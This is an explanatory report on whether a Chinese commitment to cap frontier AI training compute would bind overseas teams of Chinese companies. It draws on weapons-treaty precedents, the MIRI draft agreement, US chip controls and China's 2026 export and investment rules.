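# Overseas research teams of Chinese AI companies, and whether Chinese limits on AI would reach them

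## What Chinese restraint would mean for research teams abroad

Several Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei, employ artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the United States, Singapore and Europe. These researchers work for a Chinese company but live under another country's laws. This is ordinary for a multinational business, but it would become a diplomatic problem under Chinese restraint, meaning an undertaking by China that its developers will not build AI beyond an agreed limit. Someone would have to decide which developers count as Chinese. No such undertaking appears to be in force, so any account of how it would work is an inference from existing law and from what governments and companies have done so far.

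Suppose China promises that no Chinese developer will train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou stay within the limit, but one of the same companies employs a team in California or Singapore that exceeds it. Whether China has broken its promise depends on the promise's wording, which nobody has written yet. It may be up to the host government, which made no such promise, to stop the team.

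The limit in this example concerns frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that the model learns from data. Whoever holds a copy of the weights, and enough chips, can run the model without any help from the company that trained it. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on it, and one such operation is a FLOP. For a language model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common estimate is

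training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An agreed limit of 10^26 FLOP (a round figure, for illustration only) would permit that run and forbid one twice as large.

A parent company holds a subsidiary's shares, appoints its directors and usually funds it. The subsidiary is still a separate company in law, and generally has the nationality of the country that registered it. The home state is where the parent has its headquarters, and the host state is where the overseas team works.

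### Three versions of the promise

A hypothetical research company is registered in Singapore and wholly owned by a parent in Hangzhou. Half of its researchers are Chinese citizens, and it rents all its chips from a data centre. China could word its promise in three ways, each with a different result for this team.

- Under a territorial version, which covers only activity on Chinese territory, the whole team may carry on.
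- Under a control version, which also covers activity abroad by companies under Chinese control, the whole team must stop.
- Under a citizenship version, which also covers Chinese citizens wherever they work, half of the researchers must stop and the other half may carry on.

The territorial version would be the easiest for China to keep, since every data centre in question is in China, where Chinese inspectors can reach it. It would also be the easiest to get around. The parent could train the model described above in Hangzhou, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and send the weights to Singapore, where the team could continue the training with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If each rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips would do this in about 145 days. The finished model would have used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the limit, although neither site exceeded it alone. A territorial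 promise would need a rule for counting computation across borders, or at least a rule on sending weights abroad.

The control version closes that gap, and China could enforce much of it without Singapore's help. International law allows a state to make rules for its own citizens and companies abroad, but not to send officials into another country to enforce them without that country's consent. China would not need to send anyone, because the parent's directors and assets are in Hangzhou, and a Chinese regulator could order the directors to shut the project down or stop paying for it. "Control" is hard to define, however. Full ownership clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a forty per cent stake does, or a company whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters abroad. A parent that wanted the work to continue could also sell the team.

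A promise tied to citizenship would also cover Chinese citizens at American and European laboratories. The United States would be unlikely to welcome a rule that let Beijing decide when some of an American company's staff must stop work. China would have little direct power over researchers who stayed abroad, though it could punish those who came home or put pressure on relatives in China. Arms control treaties differ in whether their obligations depend on territory, control or nationality.

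### What the team needs, and who can cut it off

A written promise could stop a team, and so could taking away something it cannot work without. The Singapore team needs people, code and weights, computing power, and money, and no single government controls all four.

Singapore decides which foreign researchers may work there, so it could remove half the staff by refusing to renew their work passes. China also has power over these researchers, because it can impose an exit ban, which forbids a citizen visiting home from leaving again.

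China's rules matter most for code and weights, at least where the parent company supplies them. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the proposals cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface, which lets a user send requests to a model that runs elsewhere. If the final rules keep that distinction, the Singapore team could continue to query a model in Hangzhou but might need a licence to receive its weights. The controls would not cover technology that a company has already published, which could matter a great deal to a team willing to further train an openly released model.

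The United States has the most control over computing power because the most capable chips are American designs. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using these chips through data centres in third countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres overseas would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. How much of that remains available will depend on enforcement. Washington adopted the rule to keep ahead of a rival, and it would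 apply whether or not China had promised restraint. For a team with no chips of its own, the effect could be much the same as a ban on training.

Money comes from Hangzhou, and China can restrict capital leaving the country. A US advisory of 30 November warned companies about six decrees of the State Council, China's cabinet, which Washington described as restricting transfers of technology and capital, among other things. El Balad's *اتهامات لا أساس لها.. الصين ترد على تحذيرات أمريكية*, an Egyptian news report, adds that the advisory covered immigration controls and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman defended the country's rules as a sovereign right. The advisory is the US government's unfriendly reading of Chinese law. Still, cutting funding would probably be Beijing's quickest way to close a wholly owned subsidiary, though it would work less well on a team that could find other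 investors.

### What to ask of each company

Any real company in this position raises three questions: would the promise apply to its overseas team, would the host state enforce it, and where would the researchers go if the team closed?

Whether Chinese limits would reach an overseas team depends partly on the version of the promise and partly on facts about the company, such as who owns it, who appoints its managers, where it is registered and what passports its researchers hold. Companies can change most of these facts, some of them quickly, so a team covered by the control version one year may have a different owner the next.

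Enforcement by the host country would differ between California and Singapore, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States were the other party, it would have strong reason to object to a Chinese-owned team in California that trained past the limit, although it would still need a domestic law that allowed officials to act. Singapore, as a third party, would have no duty to close a lawful business because of China's promise to another state, and it would lose skilled jobs if it did. It might cooperate anyway to stay on good terms with both powers, but that would be a political choice that either power could try to influence.

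Researchers would keep their expertise after a team closed. Those who returned to China would come under the limit there, and the restraint would work as intended. Others might join an American laboratory, perhaps one in the same city, and do similar work for a competitor that had made no commitment to restraint. This gives Beijing a reason to avoid the control version, or to accept it only if American companies took on a matching limit. It could also give Washington a reason to press for the control version and then hire the researchers it released. Neither government has put forward such a position; these incentives follow from the researchers' ability to move.

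### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

China and the United States have begun to discuss AI within their existing trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks.

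The two governments formalized the arrangement during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which nearly match. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term. Neither passage mentions a limit on training or a duty to restrain any developer.

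On 10 November, Bessent described the purpose more fully, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

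Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This would limit how AI is used but leave companies free to train models of any size. The agreement also rests on Bessent's word, since no written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

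Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*, for The Epoch Times, that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told an interviewer that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". A ceiling on training, checked by inspectors, would seem to conflict with that second remark. His officials are also committed to staying ahead of China, so it is hard to see what limit Washington would offer in return for a Chinese one.

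The two sides then set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

Even the proposals for what should come next stop well short of a ceiling. Three days before the planned round, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a duty would apply to releasing a model, whereas Chinese restraint would apply to training one. Under that duty, the Singapore team could train a model of any size, and the two governments would still have to settle whether a release from Singapore by a subsidiary of a Hangzhou company counted as Chinese.

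## How treaties deal with forbidden work done abroad

The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons are the closest precedents for Chinese limits on AI. The governments that wrote them had to decide what to do about a scientist who makes these weapons in another country. Each treaty handles work abroad differently, and none of the relevant clauses mentions subsidiaries.

### The wording of three weapons treaties

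The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the broadest wording. Under Article IV, each party must prohibit and prevent the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Article III also bars parties from helping anyone else make them, according to the United Nations disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. "Control" in Article IV means control by a government. An army base abroad or land occupied by a state's troops would qualify, but the term is harder to apply to a private laboratory.

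The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more specific. It covers private chemical firms as well as government facilities, so a great deal depends on national law, as the OPCW, the organization that oversees the convention, points out. Article VII(1), which appears in full on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives each party three duties:

- to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the convention forbids to states, and to back this with criminal penalties
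- not to permit such activity in any place under its control
- to extend its criminal law to the same activity by its citizens anywhere in the world.

On a party's own territory, the convention covers both natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (such as companies). Outside that territory, the party's duty covers only natural persons. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is a Singaporean legal person, so a duty worded this way would not require China to control what it does there.

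Suppose an AI agreement copied Article VII, and China joined but Singapore did not. For the Singapore team, this would work much like the citizenship version of the promise. The half of the staff who are Chinese citizens would commit a crime under Chinese law if they continued the forbidden work, but their colleagues and the company would not.

The parent in Hangzhou would be covered, because it is a legal person on Chinese territory. Article I of the convention also forbids assisting anyone in a prohibited activity. If the AI agreement copied that ban too, the parent would break Chinese law by paying for prohibited work in Singapore or sending model weights there. This would narrow the gap for companies, which would matter most for a subsidiary with its own revenue, its own code and rented chips.

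The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deals less with people. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. This promise binds governments, and the article doesn't mention citizens or companies. Article III requires these states to accept international inspection of their nuclear material, including material in activities they control anywhere. It also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor the material.

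The export rule applies to goods that cross a border, whoever owns the company that receives them. For AI, the equivalent goods would be chips and model weights. Such a rule would affect the Singapore team only while it needed supplies from a member country.

### Which country a company belongs to

The leading case on the nationality of companies is *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and kept its head office there. In 1936, its subsidiaries, some with registered offices in Canada and others in Spain, supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sought compensation from Spain, arguing that Belgians held most of the shares. Spain replied that Belgium had not proved this.

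The court ruled by fifteen votes to one that Belgium could not bring the claim. It held that the right to protect a company ordinarily belongs to the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada. By the same test, the Singapore subsidiary is Singaporean, even if its parent in Hangzhou owns every share.

The judgment still leaves room for China and the United States to write an ownership test into their agreement. It concerned which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state may give the company orders. The court also accepted that the law sometimes treats a company according to who owns it, and cited the treatment of enemy property during and after the world wars. The agreement could define a Chinese developer as any company in which a Chinese parent holds more than half the votes or appoints most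 of the directors. Singapore could still treat the company as its own.

Borrowing the phrase "under its control anywhere" from the Biological Weapons Convention would be simpler but probably not enough. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the state directed or controlled that particular conduct. State ownership of the company is not sufficient. In the Singapore example the owner is a private company, so China is even further removed. The United States could argue that Beijing has so much power over Chinese companies that it also controls their subsidiaries. China would have good reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would make China answerable for every Chinese-owned laboratory in the world.

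Diplomats tried to divide this responsibility from 1995 to 2001, when the BWC Ad Hoc Group negotiated a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Under one draft, each state would declare the relevant facilities on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owned them. The negotiators could not agree on what to do about a facility on one state's territory but under another's control. One option excused the state where the facility was located from declaring it, and the other required that state only to report that the facility was there. A later text proposed a definition of the host state for such cases, but this was also in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. The talks collapsed before the wider agreement was finished.

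### Binding the host state directly

Another approach is to require every country to stop forbidden work on its territory, whoever owns the company doing it. The UN Security Council did this in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. Two months earlier, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts that his network was sending to Libya, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time.

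The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states without their individual consent. Every state must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from financing such attempts. States must also secure the relevant materials and control their export.

A similar resolution on AI would require Singapore to stop the team whether its owners were in Hangzhou, California or Singapore. China and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council and could propose it together. They would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. In 2004 several governments complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world, and a limit on a commercial technology would probably meet stronger opposition.

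The drafters would also need to redefine who is covered. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If an AI resolution kept this wording, a host government could license a laboratory and then claim that the laboratory was acting under its authority.

States have carried out Resolution 1540 slowly and unevenly. Malaysia, for example, did not pass its export control law until 2010. In 2011 the Security Council acknowledged in Resolution 1977 that full implementation was a "long-term task".

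The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires national laws, and many countries have been slow to pass them. By 31 July 2020, 23 years after the convention took effect, 119 parties (62 per cent) had laws that covered all the initial measures and another 39 (20 per cent) had laws that covered some of them, according to the OPCW (2021). That leaves about 35 countries in neither group, all of which had joined by choice. Governments that had never wanted an AI limit might be slower still, and those that pass a law may not enforce it.

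### Drafts written for AI

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The convention contains no duty specific to general-purpose models.

Researchers have also drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers regard artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, as a threat to human survival.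 The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its fifteen articles would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one sixtieth of the example run in Hangzhou. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors from both countries. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

None of the articles mentions subsidiaries or citizens abroad. Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions", and Article IV forbids it to permit a run above the limit by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction". If Singapore joined, it would have to stop the team, because the team works on its territory. If Singapore stayed out, China could argue that its duty ended at the border, and the United States could argue that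 China's duty extended to any company taking orders from Hangzhou.

The draft deals better with a training run split between two countries. Further training of an existing model has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. A parent company could train a model to just under 10^24 FLOP in Hangzhou, but a team in another member country could then add only about a tenth as much in one run. The limit applies to each run, and the draft has no express rule for adding runs together. The limit would not apply in a country that had not joined.

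Articles V to VII mainly regulate chips. Each party must place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspectors. The monitoring would be the same regardless of the renter's nationality, so a Chinese-owned team could not avoid it by using a data centre in another member country. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

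### Research as distinct from training

A team can also advance AI by finding methods that achieve more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Besides training, Article VIII would therefore restrict some research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose models and on more efficient chips.

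Paragraph 4 of Article VIII comes closest to dealing with an overseas team. It bars parties from assisting prohibited research, for example by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by supplying chips. The accompanying notes describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for the part within its jurisdiction. In the Singapore example, China would have to deal with the money and instructions coming from Hangzhou, even if Singapore had not joined.

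Paragraph 4 seems intended to reach people as well as governments, since the MIRI Technical Governance Team's separate explanation of the agreement describes it as binding on "Parties and their persons" anywhere. But the paragraph names only the parties, which are governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to forbid its people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. Article VIII of the agreement has a comparable rule for conducting prohibited research but not for assisting it. Adding a sentence that extends the rule to assistance could fix this and would clearly cover the parent company's funding, though the subsidiary would still be beyond China's direct reach.

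Research would be harder for inspectors to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers created around half of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to test its methods properly would need more chips and become easier to notice.

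Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so many of the proposals concern the researchers themselves. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in selected organizations. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A Chinese official could then be present when a Chinese citizen is interviewed in Singapore. The official might protect the researcher from a hostile interviewer, but would also make it harder for the researcher to report a Chinese company.

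Scher also proposes search warrants approved by an international judge, whom the host country would have to accept. This is meant to avoid both lax inspections by the host's own officials and overreach by foreign ones. The warrants depend on the host's cooperation, so they would be of little use in a country that opposed the agreement. Any rule based on citizenship would also cover less of the work if, as Scher expects, AI systems do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect.

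### Countries that stay outside

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that parties to the MIRI draft would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside it, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so. Article XII would allow parties to use sanctions and visa bans against any state or company that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not its government had joined. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

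This part of the draft has a weak legal basis when applied to countries outside the treaty. China and the United States could promise each other not to object to an attack on a data centre in Singapore, but Singapore would keep its right to object. Refusing to sell chips to a commercial research team is much more plausible than using force against it.

Scher and colleagues also suggest a friendlier arrangement, in which Taiwan would treat an AI agreement as it treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. Singapore could accept AI inspections on similar terms without becoming a full member of the AI agreement.

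### The objection to reaching people and companies abroad

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would go further than the text of the agreement. It argues that researchers should know they risk arrest for dangerous work even if they move to a country outside the coalition. The main objection is that such a rule would interfere with the host country's right to set the law on its own territory, and that the home country could rarely enforce it. China, for example, has no extradition treaty with the United States.

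The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids this conflict because almost every country belongs to it. A chemist who makes nerve agent abroad is usually breaking the host country's law too, and Article VII(2) requires parties to give each other legal assistance. An AI agreement between two countries would have neither advantage at first.

Orders to companies can cause the same conflict. In the 1960s the US Treasury ordered the American company Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a contract for trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court. Although the American parent owned about two thirds of the shares, a Paris appeal court in 1965 upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary and carry out the contract. A court in Singapore might not do the same for an AI team, but the case shows how a host country can defeat an order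 that reaches a subsidiary through its owner.

MIRI's researchers do not answer the sovereignty objection directly. An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and offers the wording as an illustration. The researchers' practical answer is to bring host countries into the treaty by offering members access to computing power and putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Once a host has joined, it enforces the ban under its own law and the conflict mostly disappears.

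The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes paid positions in safer work for researchers who might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments set a precedent in 1994, when they established the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Offering researchers a job requires much less help from the host government than arresting them, but the pay would have to compete with salaries at AI companies.

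## China's 2026 rules on technology, investment and travel

China already has rules that affect overseas teams, including several added in 2026 on investment abroad, the export of AI technology and people's freedom to leave the country. The new rules control what leaves China, including the money, code, weights and staff that the Singapore team gets from Hangzhou. None of them limits how large a model a company may train.

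The rules differ in legal force. Order 837 on investment and Decree 841 on exit bans are State Council regulations, which rank just below the laws of the national legislature, and both are fully in force. Ministries issue announcements that fill in details, such as which technologies need an export licence. The commerce ministry's Announcement 48 on AI technology is partly in force and partly a draft.

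### Money and the help that comes with it

Order 837 took effect on 1 July 2026. It binds investors based in mainland China, whether companies, other organizations or individual residents, according to Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun. It applies when these investors gain ownership, control or management rights in a foreign business by putting in capital, buying shares, lending money or guaranteeing debts. The order plainly covers the parent in Hangzhou. Because the subsidiary is in Singapore, the order reaches it mainly through the parent.

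Article 33 also covers an investor's reinvestment abroad of earnings from its foreign assets, so an overseas team with its own revenue is not necessarily exempt. The State Council's departments have not yet written the detailed rules on this.

Under Article 13, investors may not use an overseas investment to export prohibited technology, or to export restricted technology without permission. They also may not get round these limits by sending technicians abroad, arranging for staff to work there, giving remote technical guidance or training people across borders. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou explains to the Singapore team on a video call how to keep a very large training run from failing. If the method is on the restricted list, the parent company needs a licence for the call, even though no file has crossed the border.

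This makes ordinary cooperation inside a company legally risky. Xie and colleagues advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can access domestic systems, model parameters or research environments. Many multinationals would give their engineers that access by default. But Article 13 applies only to technology that another Chinese rule prohibits or restricts, so its effect on AI research depends heavily on the list in Announcement 48.

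Article 15 is potentially broader because it sets up a security review for any overseas investment that affects or may affect national security, whether or not listed technology is involved. Xie and colleagues compare it to the US system for reviewing outbound investment. The authorities have not yet settled which investments they will review or how companies should file, so it is unclear whether routinely paying salaries in Singapore would qualify.

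The penalties fall on the investor. For breaches such as making a prohibited investment, skipping the required approval or refusing to cooperate with a security review, the authorities can order a company to stop investing or to dispose of its shares or assets by a deadline. They can also confiscate illegal gains, bar the company from further investment abroad for one to three years, and fine it up to 10 per cent of the investment. A parent that had put $300 million into the Singapore team could be fined up to $30 million. The maximum fine for an executive is 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

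Forced disposal is the harshest of these for the parent, but it may not stop the research. If the parent sells the Singapore subsidiary to an investor from another country, the researchers can keep their jobs and continue the same training run under the new owner. The sale would protect China's interest in how its companies invest, but it would do little to uphold an agreement meant to keep anyone from building the model.

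### The list of AI technologies

China's main list of sensitive civilian technologies is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The catalogue has covered some AI for years. China added algorithms in 2020, when the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

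On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 more entries in Announcement 48, including the 23 on AI. Of these 23, six are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The banned items include software that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the full range, which includes chip design and synthetic media detection.

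For an overseas research team, the most important entry is a licence requirement for the core technology of large models. This technology includes the weights, checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The requirement applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which here means weights.
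- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export, on a measure such as overall performance, a specialized skill, usage, safety or training efficiency.

No released Chinese model appeared to have met the first test, 10^26 FLOP of training compute, by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The same threshold appeared in a 2023 US executive order and in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Chinese and US officials therefore already know it, which could make it a natural starting point for an agreed limit. But the Chinese draft requires a licence for a model that reaches the threshold to leave the country, and does not stop developers from training one.

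The second test catches more. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and three from Alibaba and Baidu. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. This saves computation, so a model can be very large without coming near 10^26 FLOP. The name of one Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an assumption for illustration), the estimate would be

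6 × (95 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is only about a ninth of the first threshold, but the model is well above the second.

The third test is the vaguest, because the draft does not name an organization to rank models. A model could qualify by ranking tenth on a single narrow measure. The Hangzhou model from the earlier example, with 500 billion weights and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below the first two thresholds. But it would have used about three times as much computation as any Chinese model released by October, so it would very likely rank in the top ten on at least one measure. The parent would then need a licence to send the model's weights to Singapore.

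Two other entries could affect the same team. One restricts models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this restriction may apply even if only the model leaves China and the original data does not. The draft makes exceptions for data that anyone can lawfully obtain and, under further conditions, for models with no more than 0.1 per cent important data. The other entry covers certain methods for connecting and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The Singapore team rents exactly 10,000, so if it rented any more, it might need a licence to use its parent's software to run them.

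### A draft with one part already in force

The list is still a draft. The two ministries announced that they "intend to revise" (拟修订) the catalogue and invited comments until 15 November. They do not appear to have adopted the revision by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a consultation draft on 3 December, although the firm seems to have written the article before the comment period ended.

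The Economist overstated the restrictions at around the same time. Its article, which the Hindustan Times published as *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, said that China had "passed laws banning the export of AI technologies", including frontier models and source code. The ministries had only proposed the list, and for the core technology of the largest models they had proposed a licence requirement rather than a ban.

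Reuters expected adoption by the end of the year, which would be quick by past standards. The ministries published an earlier draft in late 2022 and adopted it on 21 December 2023. They published the next on 2 January 2025 and adopted it on 15 July, according to *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control. The wording may also change. In 2023 the ministries dropped some proposed entries and narrowed others after hearing from industry, as 段志超, 鲁学振 and colleagues (2024), also of Han Kun, explain in *因时而变*.

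What did take effect on 16 October is a duty to register. Until the final list replaces the draft, anyone who exports a technology on it must first report the export to the commerce ministry. The duty includes exports that had started but not finished by that date. It applies in these situations:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- A company allows someone abroad to use technology from inside China.
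- The owner or actual controller of technology inside China becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry gives notice that some other kind of export needs registration.

Exporters must identify the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and estimate the value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. ChinaTalk also connects the rule on foreign controllers to Manus, an AI company that moved to Singapore and was sold to Meta before Chinese authorities reversed the sale.

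Registration has not stopped companies from releasing models so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a Chinese state media account that IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account gives the government's side, and registering may have been easier for these two large companies than it would be for a small one. The ministry's published answers on the announcement do not mention a penalty for failing to register.

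### Getting a model to Singapore

In those answers, the ministry said the basic test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere abroad. Who owns the technology afterwards does not decide the question, so moving a model's weights to Singapore is an export even if the parent keeps all rights to the model and runs it there itself. The result for the Singapore team depends on the route the technology takes.

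| What the parent does with a restricted model | Treatment if the ministries adopt the draft |
|---|---|
| Keeps it in Hangzhou and lets the team use it through an API or app | No export control on the model |
| Sends the weights to a computing centre that the parent owns and runs in Singapore | Export licence required; may be automatic |
| Sends the weights to a data centre that the team rents from another company | Export licence required; probably the ordinary kind |
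| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export licence required; may be automatic, with no control once the weights are public |

With an automatic licence, the ministry expects exports to go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports them. An ordinary licence takes much longer and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, involves two steps. The company must first ask permission to negotiate the export, which can take up to 30 business days. Once it has a signed contract, it must apply for a permit, which can take another 15. Together the two steps can take nine working weeks, not counting the negotiations. A company could accept that delay for a finished model, but probably not for code that changes every day.

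The team in the example rents its chips, so it would probably not qualify for the easier treatment from Beijing. Moving to a centre owned by its Chinese parent would solve that problem. Chinese-owned centres would have the simplest access to Chinese weights, but they would also have the most difficulty obtaining American chips because of the US licence rule of 16 November.

The team could also collect a large number of a model's responses through an API and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The ministry did not clearly forbid this in its answers, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that companies should not assume that everything they supply through an interface is free of control.

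The draft is more permissive than an idea the authorities had considered earlier. In July they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Such a restriction might also have cut off the Singapore team's API access.

### Sharing code inside a company

Large companies usually keep their code in shared repositories that engineers in several countries can open. The draft does not specify whether the parent company could keep sharing a restricted model's code this way, and this is the most important question it leaves open for overseas teams.

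Such sharing appears to be an export under the ministry's basic test, because the code comes from Hangzhou, the subsidiary is a separate company under Singapore law, and its engineers are abroad. Article 13 of Order 837 supports this reading, since it treats even remote guidance as a possible transfer. The ministry's registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to sharing within a group.

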